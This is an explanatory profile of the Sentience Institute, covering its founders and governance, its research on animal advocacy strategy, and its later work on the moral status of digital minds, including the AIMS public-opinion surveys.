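# The people who founded, led and staffed the Sentience Institute

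## Who founded the Sentience Institute, and who has led it?

The Sentience Institute is a small American research nonprofit that studies how people come to care about beings unlike themselves. It focused mostly on farmed animals at first and now focuses mostly on artificial minds. Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese launched it in June 2017, with Witwicki as executive director and Reese as research director. They married in 2020 and now publish as Kelly Anthis and Jacy Reese Anthis, but older citations use their earlier names.

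The institute is based on the idea of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society thinks worth considering for their own sake. Moral circle expansion is growth over time in the number and kinds of beings included. The founders' criterion for inclusion is sentience, the capacity for positive and negative experience, such as pleasure and pain. In the Sentience Institute launch announcement, they pictured a society that fully considers the interests of all sentient beings, whatever their sex, race, species, location or "substrate". "Substrate" means the material a mind runs on, so even at the founding this description could include machines.

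The institute focused first on farmed animals because its whole mission was too large to take on at once. Companies were making cage-free commitments, new animal-free foods such as the Impossible Burger were appearing, and advocacy groups wanted research on strategy. In late 2020 the institute added a second focus, artificial sentience, meaning sentience in a machine or program, if it exists. *2021 End of Year Summary* (Ladak, 2021) explained that nearly all sentient beings today are biological, that artificial ones may be far more common in the far future, and that few if any other organisations had made their inclusion a priority. The argument depends heavily on that forecast about the far future, and it appeals most to people who agree with longtermists that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

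Within two years the addition had become the institute's main focus. Sentience Institute (2022) put "digital minds" at the centre of its work, and Sentience Institute (2023) called factory farming "our focus before 2021". Digital minds are AI systems that have, or appear to have, mental faculties such as reasoning, emotion and agency. The term is broader than artificial sentience and easier to work with, because researchers can study how people treat a chatbot that seems to feel without first settling whether it does. The institute continued its animal work on a smaller scale. Donors who cared most about factory farming earmarked money for it, and Pauketat (2026) reported in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the institute was still collecting data for its survey on animals and food.

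### Out of Sentience Politics

Both founders came from Sentience Politics, a project that the Effective Altruism Foundation had incubated since 2014. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others.) The project combined political campaigns for animals with research on how to advocate for them, and after a strategic review the foundation decided to split the two into separate organisations. According to the foundation's *Update on the future of Sentience Politics*, the campaigners kept the name and were starting a national initiative in Switzerland to ban factory farming. Witwicki and Reese continued the advocacy research at the new institute, with a seed grant of $60,000 to cover costs through December. The Centre for Effective Altruism, already a registered charity, accepted donations on the institute's behalf until the institute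 had its own tax-exempt status.

Witwicki had been director of communications at Sentience Politics and, before that, a front-end software engineer who co-organised a grassroots animal group. The Sentience Institute's *Disclosures* page also lists Witwicki's earlier work with Animal Place and with Direct Action Everywhere, a network known for confrontational protest. Reese had been a senior fellow at Sentience Politics and, earlier, a researcher and board chair at Animal Charity Evaluators. They therefore knew the advocates they meant to advise, and had worked for some of the groups whose tactics they would evaluate.

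At the launch, the founders committed to publishing their mistakes and to changing direction, or even disbanding, if they found that they could do more good elsewhere. When a reader asked how they would track progress, they said they would make predictions about their own output and, ideally, have an external party evaluate the evidence they produced.

### Witwicki's three years as executive director

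Witwicki's biography on the Sentience Institute website says she quickly grew the organisation's financial support, built and managed the website, hired and managed staff with Reese, edited the staff's research, spoke at conferences and did research herself. This is the institute's own account of its founder, but other records support much of it. Revenue rose from about $185,000 in 2018 to $311,000 in 2019, then fell to $138,000 in 2020, according to the tax data in Siviq's *Sentience Institute Inc*, a profile on a site that republishes nonprofit filings.

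According to the first-year review she signed (Sentience Institute, 2017), the first hire, J. Mohorčich, came from political science and joined in October 2017. For 2018 she budgeted four salaries of $42,000 each, with no premium for the executive director. The institute had no office and instead budgeted $2,000 for its three New York staff to have lunch every two weeks.

The fourth team member joined in late summer 2018. Much of the institute's effort that year went into promoting Reese's book *The End of Animal Farming*. Witwicki's public work was smaller in scale and aimed more at people inside the movement. She spoke about diversity on a plenary at the Animal Rights National Conference, taught a session on institutional change to a graduate class at New York University, took questions from The Humane League's staff, and wrote a post on equity and inclusion (Sentience Institute, 2018).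 The founders had deliberately put research output ahead of organisation-building, and in 2019 the institute went back to write the internal documentation for research and operations that they had skipped (Sentience Institute, *2019 End of Year Summary*, 2019).

### The antislavery case study

Witwicki began her largest piece of research, *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis 2017), part-time in late 2016, before the institute was founded, and it came out in December 2017. The paper is about what led the British government to abolish the transatlantic slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and what modern movements, above all the one against animal farming, should learn from this.

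The study bases its narrative on one recent general history, *Bury the Chains*, which it checks and extends with other histories and parliamentary records. It summarises its advice near the start, then gives a chronology. It then covers the similarities between the two movements, followed by the differences, sorted by whether they should make ending animal farming harder or easier, or have an unclear effect. The full strategic implications have a separate section, so a reader can accept the history without accepting the conclusions drawn from it.

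The main lesson is to campaign for institutional change more than for changes in what individuals buy. When advocates do ask consumers to act, they should pick one symbol of the problem, as the abolitionists did with slave-grown sugar, and connect it to the political campaign. A movement should also look for a large legislative goal that the public will accept more readily than outright abolition. Ending the slave trade was such a goal, because it greatly weakened slavery without freeing anyone already enslaved.

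The study is more cautious about smaller welfare reforms. It concludes that they probably build momentum rather than complacency, at least if advocates present them as steps towards abolition and do not oversell what they do for the victims, and if the industry fails to implement them fully. The third condition is an odd one for a strategist because the industry controls it. The study also advises advocates to publicise the stories of a few individual victims, blame society as a whole rather than the people in the industry, and be wary of dramatic protest before the goal has broad support. The advice about protest fits poorly with the style of Direct Action Everywhere, which is some evidence that Witwicki was not simply reading her earlier activism into the past.

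The study bases its comparison of the two movements only on the fact that both institutions treated sentient beings as property and discriminated by group membership. It warns that cruder comparisons have often degraded Black people, and that slavery's defenders themselves likened Africans to animals. It also acknowledges that historians disagree about basic matters such as the economic value of the slave trade, and that its account of the modern movement focuses more on the United States than on other countries.

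The British movement also won, and we can't learn from a single success whether movements that failed used the same tactics. In a separate report on British abolition, Animal Charity Evaluators asked whether an eighteenth-century campaign can teach much when its social context was so different. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown traces the movement's timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which created new political and moral conditions. If Brown is right, good timing explains some of the success that might be credited to strategy.

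In her review of 2017, Witwicki called the findings mostly confirmatory, as she had expected, because animal advocates had already looked at antislavery, though more superficially. She also wrote that she and Reese had favoured institutional messages for some time, so the main lesson matched what they already believed.

The institute's later case studies partly test the antislavery study's lessons. Sentience Institute's *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* looked for findings shared by five of them. It still favored institutional tactics over individual diet change, but it advised focusing less on how prominent a cause is in public debate, whereas the antislavery study had given instructions for bringing an issue to public attention. The lesson on small reforms also became weaker, because work on American campaigns against the death penalty and for prisoners' rights suggested that incremental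 improvements can discourage fundamental ones.

### Who ran it after 2020

Witwicki's three years as executive director ended around mid-2020. That November, Anthis (2020) signed the *2020 End of Year Summary* as co-founder and told donors that the institute was fully remote and employed "no administrative staff". The summary lists no executive director.

Different people signed the later summaries. Ali Ladak, a researcher, signed the one for 2021. The 2023 summary gave a contact address in the name of Michael, which suggests Michael Dello-Iacovo, then on the staff. Jacy Anthis signed again for 2024, and Janet Pauketat, a research fellow, signed for 2025. The signatures on these fundraising letters show who spoke for the institute to its donors, usually a working researcher, but they are weak evidence of who made decisions. The institute also continued to devote staff to management. It hired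 a generalist in early 2022, and administration took 22% of spending in 2023, most of it staff time, up from 3% in 2020.

The public record does not show whether anyone succeeded Witwicki as executive director. The Sentience Institute team page lists her as executive director for the first three years and lists nobody else with that title. The tax return for 2024 names no executive director, and Jacy Anthis signed it as "Research Fellow". The board may have left the post empty, or divided its duties among the staff without a formal decision.

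The Sentience Institute (2017) bylaws give most of the day-to-day power to the executive director, who hires and dismisses staff, sets their pay and runs operations. The chair of the board coordinates a yearly review of the director's performance.

### Two founders on a board of four

The 2024 return lists four unpaid directors: Jacy Anthis (chair), Jorge Lugo (secretary), Kelly Anthis and Sean Richardson. The founders, Jacy and Kelly Anthis, are married and hold half the seats. Their control depends on the voting rules, which the 2017 bylaws set out fairly precisely.

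Half the directors make a quorum, and a simple majority of those present decides ordinary business. If only the founders attend a meeting, they can pass an ordinary motion. If all four directors attend, the founders can together block any motion but need a third vote to pass one. Removing a director normally takes a majority of the entire board, which is three votes of four, so neither the founders nor Lugo and Richardson can remove a member of the other pair without a vote from that pair. Amending the bylaws takes two-thirds of the directors, which is also three votes.

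The protection is strongest for financial conflicts. The conflict-of-interest policy covers a spouse's financial interests as well as a director's own, and a director with a conflict must leave the room for the discussion and the vote. Only Lugo and Richardson could therefore vote on paying either founder. Read literally, the bylaws make such a payment impossible for this board, since paying any director requires the votes of two-thirds of all directors in office, and two votes would fall short. The disinterested directors alone can also remove a director for concealing a conflict.

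The policy does not cover decisions in which the founders have no financial interest, such as what the institute studies or how well one of them has done the job. Two other rules might help. Directors may serve two consecutive two-year terms and must then leave for at least a year, and no employee may chair the board. Jacy Anthis is both chair and an unpaid research fellow, so the second rule applies to him only if an unpaid fellow counts as an employee. None of this is evidence that the founders have misused their position, but it does mean that the rest of the board would find it hard to win a serious disagreement with them.

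The Sentience Institute has responded to worries about accountability mostly by disclosing information. Its *Transparency* page offers its bylaws, tax returns and a harassment and discrimination policy. The mistakes page it promised at launch lists errors by year from 2017 to 2022. Its first published estimates of factory farming used too low a figure for laying hens and swapped two variables for fish, and a lapse in workers' compensation insurance led to a fine. Some entries name a founder. Kelly overlooked a moderately sized donation and failed to thank the donor, and Jacy started a large messaging experiment that should have waited for a quantitative researcher.

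In December 2017, Witwicki wrote that she had left the deadline for the antislavery study fairly open-ended and that this had been the right approach. The institute revises that account in an entry on its mistakes page, saying that setting up the organisation took longer than expected, which led to a rush to finish by the end of November, and that the research phase could have stopped earlier.

Most small nonprofits are less candid, but the people who run the institute choose the entries themselves, and they say they have left out a small number to protect privacy. The entries cover research, hiring, payroll, publicity and fundraising. None is about the board's membership or the vacant top post.

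## What has Jacy Reese Anthis researched and argued?

Jacy Reese Anthis, the institute's co-founder and board chair, worked first on the minds of animals and later on those that AI systems have, or seem to have. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Anthis, 2023) lists a neuroscience degree from the University of Texas, work in Joshua Greene's moral cognition laboratory at Harvard, and a summer at the charity evaluator GiveWell, all before he worked at Animal Charity Evaluators. In a 2015 essay for Vox, he argued that people should help starving, injured or ill wild animals if they can do so safely and effectively. Some critics replied that humans should leave nature alone, and others that farmed animals should come first.

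Much of his later work follows the same reasoning. In *Thinking Through "Digital Minds" w/ Jacy Reese-Anthis*, an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he said that he wants the greatest happiness for the greatest number of sentient beings, so he focuses on very large groups that few people are helping. He said that there are over a hundred billion animals in the food system and that wild animals far outnumber them. He then extended the argument to digital minds.

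### The End of Animal Farming

His book *The End of Animal Farming* came out in November 2018. Most of it is about how to end factory farming, with little on whether factory farming is wrong. As in the antislavery study, Anthis advises advocates to work on institutions before individual diets. A supermarket that stops selling caged eggs affects far more purchases than a shopper who gives up eggs. He also tells advocates to use "trigger events" that suddenly draw attention to an issue, to tell stories before citing statistics, to explain how to eat without animals more than why, and to use confrontation selectively. Plant-based and cultured meat matter to the plan because they make the change easier for everyone.

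Reviewers mostly liked the book but made some serious criticisms. Rachel Riederer, in The New Republic, objected that Anthis measures suffering by numbers of animals and hours on the farm, so that a fish counts as much as a pig. Equal weighting affects strategy because fish and chickens are so numerous that they take priority over almost everything else. Nathan J. Robinson, in Current Affairs, admired the practical focus but thought the chapter on space colonisation and the rights of future robots relied on thought experiments rather than evidence. Davide Banis, in Forbes, found the book thorough but short on original ideas.

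Near the end, Anthis speculates that by 2100 "all forms of animal farming will seem outdated and barbaric". Nobody can check this for decades. It's also a forecast about attitudes, so it could come true even if many people still eat meat.

### Do half of Americans want to ban slaughterhouses?

The most quoted evidence that attitudes are already changing came from the institute's Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) survey. In 2017, 47% of US adults agreed with a ban on slaughterhouses. The result was surprising because nearly everyone in the country eats meat. Agricultural economists at Oklahoma State University put the question to their own sample in January 2018 and got about the same result. Most of the supporters in their sample said they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat. In the institute's 2021 survey, 49.1% agreed with a ban.

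The replication makes it unlikely that the first result came from an unusual sample. Both surveys used the same wording, however, so the replication can't show that people meant what they appeared to say. In the 2017 survey, only a third of respondents supported a ban on animal farming, although a ban on slaughterhouses would end most of it.

Anthis has since conceded part of this. He told Into AI Safety that "slaughterhouse" is a very negative-sounding word. When his team spelled out the practical consequences of a ban, he said, "quite a few" people still supported it but "definitely fewer". He suggested testing how people react to loaded words across many policy questions, and then separately testing how they react to the consequences of a policy.

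In 2021 he presented the AFT results to the American Sociological Association as evidence of an "individual-institutional gap", meaning that people support legal changes without making similar changes to their own diets. That would support the book's strategy, but agreeing with a survey item requires no action, and the gap may only be the difference between an opinion and a decision. In November 2024, Denver voters rejected a ban on slaughterhouses in the city by a wide margin, though the campaign was largely about jobs at a single lamb plant. The rise from 47% to 49.1% over four years is also too small to support much of a prediction about 2100.

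### The argument from the far future

Anthis had planned to turn to AI once the book was finished, and its last chapter already discussed digital minds. He and the philosopher Eze Paez set out the reasons in *Moral Circle Expansion: A Promising Strategy to Impact the Far Future*, published in Futures in 2021. Many sentient beings suffer serious harm because others give their interests no weight. The future could contain an astronomical number of beings, including kinds that don't exist yet, so the same neglect could do far more harm than it does now. Anthis and Paez treat this as an existential risk and argue that widening the moral circle is a good way to reduce it. They recommend sentience as the boundary because it is a sensible choice for people unsure which moral theory is right. They also discuss the risk of expanding the circle too far and wasting concern on things that can't benefit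 from it.

The argument depends on the claim that concern for one excluded group makes concern for others easier. Anthis and Paez cite evidence for this from individual psychology and from the history of whole societies. If the claim is wrong, kinder attitudes to chickens may not help digital minds.

Even if concern does spread, it might fade within a generation, or a few companies and governments might decide how digital minds live without asking the public. The best reply is that the rules people set while a technology is new can be hard to undo later. Pauketat makes a version of this argument when she writes that the well-being of all sentient beings depends on the norms people adopt now. This is plausible for AI, but it supports working on AI directly much more than it supports the idea that animal advocacy today will protect digital minds later.

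Anthis has also reported that people's moral concern for AIs has fallen over the past few years, which fits the theory badly. He told Into AI Safety that this was his most surprising recent finding and that he didn't know why it had happened. One possibility he raised is that people now see AI as a threat to human identity. A few years of data can't refute a claim about centuries, but concern fell while AI was becoming much more familiar and humanlike.

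In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), an essay for the institute, Anthis argues that the expected value of humanity's expansion is not highly positive. Longtermists commonly assume that a surviving humanity would do much more good than harm, and the priority many of them give to preventing human extinction makes most sense if that is true. People usually aim at good outcomes, and there has been moral progress, but people also built factory farming. Future powers could create suffering through indifference, conflict or threats, and the beings who suffer may have no say in how things are run. If he is right, longtermists should put relatively more effort into improving the future and less into preventing extinction.

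The best objection is that extinction is permanent, whereas a surviving civilisation could discover that it is doing something terrible and stop, and could still decide not to expand. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz had made this "option value" argument in 2018. Its strength depends on whether the people or systems in charge later would notice the harm and care about it, which Anthis doubts. Neither side can settle this with data, because both have to guess the values of a civilisation that doesn't exist, and small changes in those guesses can reverse the answer.

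### Is there a fact about who is conscious?

A moral view based on sentience seems to need some way of telling who is sentient. Anthis's own theory, which he calls consciousness semanticism, denies that the question has an exact answer. He published it as a book chapter in 2022. The argument runs as follows:

1. The common definitions of consciousness, such as "what it is like" to be something, are imprecise.
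2. The usual question, "Is this entity conscious?", assumes a precise property, which the entity has or lacks, or has to some definite degree.
3. So the definitions don't fit the way people use the word.
4. A property exists only if someone with all the relevant knowledge could sort every entity by whether, and how much, it has that property.
5. Nobody could do that for consciousness as people define it, so in this sense consciousness does not exist.

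Anthis claims that once scientists have described everything a bee's brain does, there is no further fact about whether the bee is "really" conscious. People would only have to decide how to use the word "conscious". He does not deny that people feel pain or that brains do remarkable things.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is very demanding. Baldness fails the same test, since no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, yet most people would say that bald men exist. Anthis can accept the comparison, because he only needs the claim that there is no hidden cut-off to discover. But then "consciousness does not exist" is a dramatic way to state a milder claim about borderline cases.

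Philosophers who take experience to be a plain fact have a deeper objection. David Chalmers, the best known of them, holds that a theory has to explain experience, not explain it away. On this view, "what it is like" refers to something each person already knows first-hand, rather than defining consciousness by description. A vague phrase can still refer to a definite thing, just as people talked about water long before anyone could say what it was made of. Semanticism alone can't answer this objection, because its argument is about words and the objection is that the evidence for consciousness is experience itself. Anthis would need a separate reason to think the phrase refers to nothing definite.

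His ethics and his theory of mind are also in slight tension. On the podcast he gave illusionism as the more popular name for his position and called himself a pragmatist, interested in how people come to treat something as having a mind. Yet he rejected the view, which he associated with the philosopher David Gunkel, that a being matters only so far as others relate to it. He said that someone suffering alone on a desert island is still suffering, and he still uses sentience to distinguish the beings whose lives people should improve from everything else. He can hold both views if "sentience" is, in his word, a "placeholder" for processes in brains and machines that people have reason to care about. People would then partly choose where to draw the boundary of the moral circle.

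Most of his research does not depend on whether there is a fact about an AI's sentience, because surveys and experiments can show what people believe about it either way.

### The Chicago doctorate

Anthis started a joint doctorate in sociology and statistics at the University of Chicago in 2020, with seven years of funding. He then spent much of it elsewhere. *Curriculum Vitae* (Anthis, 2025) lists a year as a visiting scholar at Berkeley with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a similar post at Stanford from 2024, where the computer scientist Michael Bernstein and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson hosted him. In 2025 he also worked as a student researcher at Google and then at Microsoft.

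Anthis had apparently not finished his doctorate by the spring of 2026. In May, the University of Chicago's *Directory* and Stanford University still listed him as a doctoral candidate. Stanford Data Science's *Jacy Reese Anthis* said his dissertation was about the emergence of "digital minds". In November 2026, his website mentioned neither a completed doctorate nor one in progress, so he may have finished since. His funding would last until 2027.

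The 2024 taxonomy of robot autonomy, which Anthis developed with Stephanie Kim and Sarah Sebo of Chicago, is his clearest attempt to define a term that others use loosely. Researchers had usually placed robots on a single scale, from full human control to none. Anthis (2024), in *2024 End of Year Summary*, explained that the paper splits this scale into operational autonomy, which depends on how much a human has to be involved while the robot works, and intentional autonomy, which concerns the robot's own goals. A robot vacuum cleaner that never needs help has high operational autonomy but hardly any intentional autonomy. The full taxonomy has six forms, but this split matters most for safety, since a system that works unattended raises different worries from one that pursues its own goals.

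His machine-learning papers are mostly about fairness. In 2023, he and Victor Veitch studied counterfactual fairness, the requirement that an algorithm treat a person the same way it would have if that person had belonged to a different race or gender. Nobody can observe that alternative, but Anthis and Veitch showed that, depending on what causes the bias in the data, the requirement can amount to a group measure that researchers can calculate, such as equal rates of positive decisions across groups. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2025), written with four co-authors, reaches a much less hopeful conclusion about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because one model serves too many groups of people and too many purposes for the existing definitions of fairness to apply. Anthis told Into AI Safety that fairness interests him partly as a test case, because researchers have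 expressed it mathematically more fully than any other value they might want AI to have.

Another 2025 paper argues that language models could simulate participants in social science studies. Anthis mainly has pilot studies in mind, and he thinks the method would help researchers who can't afford large samples. His interviewer, Jacob Haimes, pointed out that models represent minority views poorly, and that the poorest laboratories would rely on them most. Anthis agreed that this was a problem, and suggested checking simulations against large existing surveys and spending the money for human participants on the groups that models get wrong. He also expects simulations to do better on policy preferences than on questions about how human memory works, because a model can match people's answers without sharing the mental processes that produce them.

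*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, October 2026) is the project closest to the dissertation's subject. It draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals and computer analysis of about 371,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. Thirty of the interviews took place in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers found three recurring debates about whether AI comes from rules that experts write or from abilities that emerge with scale, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether developers should slow down or speed up. They suggest that people fall back on these familiar positions because the news changes too fast to follow and it is unclear who should be held responsible for the consequences.

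The study is descriptive, and Anthis and colleagues say they set out to build a theory from the data, not to test one. Anthis recruited the participants from the attendance lists of AI events on LinkedIn, so they were probably keener on AI than most people in the field. He also coded the interviews alone, and one of the three debates has "digital mind" at one end, a term his own institute promotes. Another researcher might have divided the same material differently.

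His other recent papers are closer to testing how AI systems behave. *HumanAgencyBench* measures how well AI assistants support users' ability to make their own choices. *CompanionSim* (2026), written with Mark Díaz and Renee Shelby, uses synthetic data to evaluate anthropomorphism (seeing human qualities in things that aren't human) in people's relationships with AI. Anthis also worked with a large team on chat logs from people whose delusions had grown in conversation with a chatbot. He has continued to write about animals, including a 2025 paper with eight co-authors on the risk that text from language models encourages harm to them.

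### AI rights and AI safety

Anthis wrote two essays for a wider public in 2023. He published "We Need an AI Rights Movement" in The Hill in March, and in Salon in May he called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety, a public research effort on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb. In *What Does Sentience Really Mean?* (2023), Anthis placed both essays in the context of the surge of mainstream discussion after ChatGPT's release, and noted that the institute itself did almost no outreach.

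The case for rights is that people may build minds that matter and treat them cruelly because they don't recognise them as such. He has also made the more familiar case for safety. In *Jacy Anthis*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, he wrote that developers are making systems whose new abilities "we will not by default control", and that far more work should go into making them safe.

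The two proposals can conflict. Researchers on a safety project would want to be free to test, alter and shut down any system they didn't trust, and serious rights for AI might forbid some of that. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also has a weakness, because the physicists at Los Alamos had one device to build and a clear way to tell whether it worked, while AI safety researchers have neither.

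He still supports the idea of rights, and in September 2025 he wrote in The Guardian that it was time to prepare for AI personhood, but his emphasis has changed. On the podcast he worried about people overestimating AI sentience as well as underestimating it, because overestimating it could draw resources away from beings who really are sentient. He said he wanted to make existing discussions of digital minds "more measured" rather than get everyone to talk about them. He thought that Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient, meant well but did more harm than good, because a system trained on human writing will naturally talk as if it had feelings.

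Anthis is more relaxed about anthropomorphism than many researchers who study language. He said that imagining what a person could do with access to your computer is a good way to understand the risks of an AI agent. He worries more about flattery and about companion apps that imply they can offer a human bond. He also fears that AI researchers could grow attached to the systems they are supposed to control. When he visited Anthropic around 2023, he noticed that staff spoke of its model Claude as a presence in the office more than people at other companies did with their models.

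Anthis's median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning human-level ability in every area, was 2036, later than many of his colleagues expect. He called the arrival of digital minds the most important event in human history.

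## What did Harris, Pauketat, Ladak, Dello-Iacovo and their colleagues find?

The institute's other researchers came from fields such as history, psychology, economics and philosophy. Anthis co-authored much of their work, but they often led it.

### Jamie Harris on reform and AI rights

Harris has a history degree from Oxford and a teaching certificate from Nottingham. According to the Sentience Institute, he also volunteered for several animal groups and managed one called Effective Animal Altruism London.

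At the institute he continued the series of case studies that Witwicki had begun with the British antislavery movement. He wrote about American campaigns against the death penalty and for prisoners' rights. These make a useful contrast with antislavery because their victories were partial or short-lived. In 1972 the Supreme Court effectively struck down the country's death penalty laws, but most states soon passed new ones, and executions resumed in 1977. Prisoners won important rights in court from the 1960s onwards, but the prison population later grew to several times its size. Advocates for farmed animals could face the same problem if they win bigger cages while the number of animals keeps rising.

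Harris and his colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment on whether reforms make people complacent. They randomly assigned 1,520 people to read about current farming practices, read about welfare reforms, or serve as a control group. Those who read about current farming opposed animal farming slightly more than the control group (d = 0.17). Those who read about reforms did not differ significantly from either group. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly support the fear that news of reforms makes people complacent or the hope that it builds momentum. It could have missed a small effect in either direction, and reading one text is very different from living through years of campaigning.

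Harris also worked on The Sentience Institute Podcast, which interviews researchers and advocates. On one episode, the psychologist Kurt Gray discussed why people would rather give up hundreds of hospital beds than let an AI make moral decisions. Gray also suggested that people may sympathise less with AIs because they can't imagine what it is like to be one.

When the institute took up artificial sentience, Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed the existing scholarship in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*. They screened 2,692 search results, including duplicates, and kept 294 works. They found that scholars widely agreed that some artificial entities could deserve moral consideration in the future, if not already. Scholars most often gave sentience or consciousness as the criterion, though others proposed autonomy, rationality or the way people relate to a machine.

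This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Harris and Anthis searched for phrases such as "robot rights" and left out works that mentioned the subject only briefly. A scholar who thinks the idea silly is unlikely to write a whole article about it. The gaps they found are more informative. Philosophers and lawyers were lead authors on 45% of the works and psychologists on only 7%, so there was little evidence about what ordinary people think. Searches for terms such as "astronomical suffering", which come closest to the institute's own worry, found far fewer works than searches about rights.

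Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, traced the subject's development and found that researchers often seemed unaware of each other. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had written about the "civil rights of robots" in 1964. William Lycan, another philosopher, argued in a 1985 article that artificial humans could have the same moral rights as anyone else, but Harris found only one later publication by another author that cited it, and that publication was about abortion. Science fiction was a more common reference point, mentioned in 37% of the works whose full text Harris could search.

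Harris wanted the field to grow, and recommended copying the publication strategies of its most successful authors, engaging with neighbouring fields, founding specialised journals and institutes, and doing more work on legal rights. He had no strict rules for choosing which works to discuss, and his explanations for why interest grew are informed guesses.

### Janet Pauketat and the AIMS survey

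Pauketat is a social psychologist with a doctorate from the University of California, Santa Barbara. She studied collective emotions in social movements at Princeton. According to the Sentience Institute, she has also worked on returning captive Asian elephants to the wild in Thailand.

In 2022 Pauketat and Anthis published *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, a study of 300 people that looked for the traits and beliefs associated with moral concern for AI. One of these was techno-animism, the belief that artificial things can have spirits. Pauketat and her colleagues used a shorter version of the study's techno-animism questions in a much larger project, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey.

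Pauketat, Harris, Ladak and Anthis designed the first wave, which 1,232 US adults answered in November and December 2021. The polling company Ipsos recruited people to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The researchers gave respondents the institute's usual definition of sentience, with happiness and suffering as examples. Most questions asked people how much they agreed or disagreed with a statement, and they could answer on a six-point scale or choose "no opinion". Others asked people to rate the mental abilities of current AIs or to guess when sentient AI would arrive. The researchers averaged related answers into combined scores, which are usually more reliable than answers to single questions.

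Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, reported these levels of agreement among people who gave an opinion:

| Statement, 2021 | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy hurting them | 81.56% |
| AIs should be subservient to humans | 80.06% |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect | 74.91% |
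| There should be a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 57.68% |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle | 48.25% |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 37.16% |
| AI welfare is one of the world's most important social issues | 30.31% |

The public showed more moral consideration than the researchers had predicted. But these percentages exclude "no opinion" answers, which made up about 17% of responses to the questions on how to treat sentient AIs, so the share of all adults who would include sentient AIs in the moral circle is probably nearer 40%. Support was weaker for anything that would require a sacrifice, and few people were willing to join a demonstration.

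Vegans showed more concern for AIs than other people did, as did people who often read or watched material about AI. Owning a robot or AI device made no significant difference. The result for vegans fits the claim, central to Anthis's argument about the far future, that concern for one excluded group spreads to others. It could equally mean that some people care about many groups to begin with.

The second wave surveyed 1,169 adults in spring 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, made 93 comparisons with 2021 and found only nine significant changes. For example, people felt more threatened by AI and thought it better at analytical thinking. Pauketat later wrote that perceptions of mind and moral concern had both risen significantly between the two waves, but in the 2023 report, concern had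 clearly risen for only one type of AI, animal-like companion robots. The two accounts probably differ because of how the team grouped the questions and how many tests they ran. Concern had not clearly fallen by 2023, so the decline Anthis has described is probably more recent.

*Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the results for the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that in 2023, 20% of people thought some AI was already sentient and 10% thought ChatGPT was. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reported that 18.8% said yes when asked directly whether any existing AI was sentient, and 20.0% answered "already" when asked to guess when sentient AI would arrive. The ChatGPT question was in a separate supplement with different respondents, so the gap between 20% and 10% is only approximate.

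For the 2024 wave, the team asked the same questions of 1,099 people from its usual panels and 1,510 from Prolific, a website where many academics recruit participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found significant differences between the two samples on 82% of the questions. In the usual sample, 17% thought that sentient AI already existed and 66% supported a ban on developing it, compared with 11% and 57% on Prolific. Differences in age, politics or experience with AI did not reliably explain the gaps. The result is awkward for the field, including the institute, because much research on digital minds relies on Prolific.

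In the main survey, support for the ban rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, while belief that sentient AI already exists hardly changed. The institute ran another wave in 2025 but does not appear to have published the results yet.

### Are these settled attitudes?

Few people have had reason to decide how society should treat a sentient machine, so some survey respondents may be making up their answers on the spot. Pauketat and colleagues discussed several versions of this objection in their report on the first wave. People may agree with whatever statement they see, or give the answer that sounds decent, especially when the question contains a word like "torture". Those who think AI sentience is impossible may answer as if it were possible because the survey implies that it is. The researchers also did not define "moral circle" or "welfare".

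They replied that people could choose "no opinion", and that many respondents also agreed with statements less favorable to AIs, such as that AIs should be subservient. They asked about sentient AIs directly rather than hypothetically because they thought people might interpret a hypothetical question differently at different times, which would make the survey waves harder to compare.

The agreement on subservience is some evidence that people weren't just trying to look kind, but it doesn't rule out automatic agreement, because someone who agrees with everything would endorse both respect and subservience. The low support for legal rights is better evidence against automatic agreement. Keeping the wording fixed helps to measure change, even if the level in any one year is unreliable, but "AI" probably meant something different to most people in 2024 than in 2021.

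In the supplement *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) repeated some of the statements without the word "sentient". Most people still said that AIs deserve respect and that torturing them is wrong, so the word can't explain all of the sympathy. But the supplement put more emphasis on risk, and it is apparently the source of the 69% figure for support for the ban on AI sentience, compared with 62% in the main survey that year. If so, the surrounding questions may have shifted the answers by several points.

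Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis also found that people who saw AI as dangerous tended to care less about how it is treated. They wrote that each wave had suggested this, but that overstates the 2021 results, in which caution about developing sentient AI was unrelated to moral consideration of it. If the link is real, warnings about AI could reduce sympathy for AIs, which would be a problem for an institute whose co-founder has called for both AI safety and AI rights.

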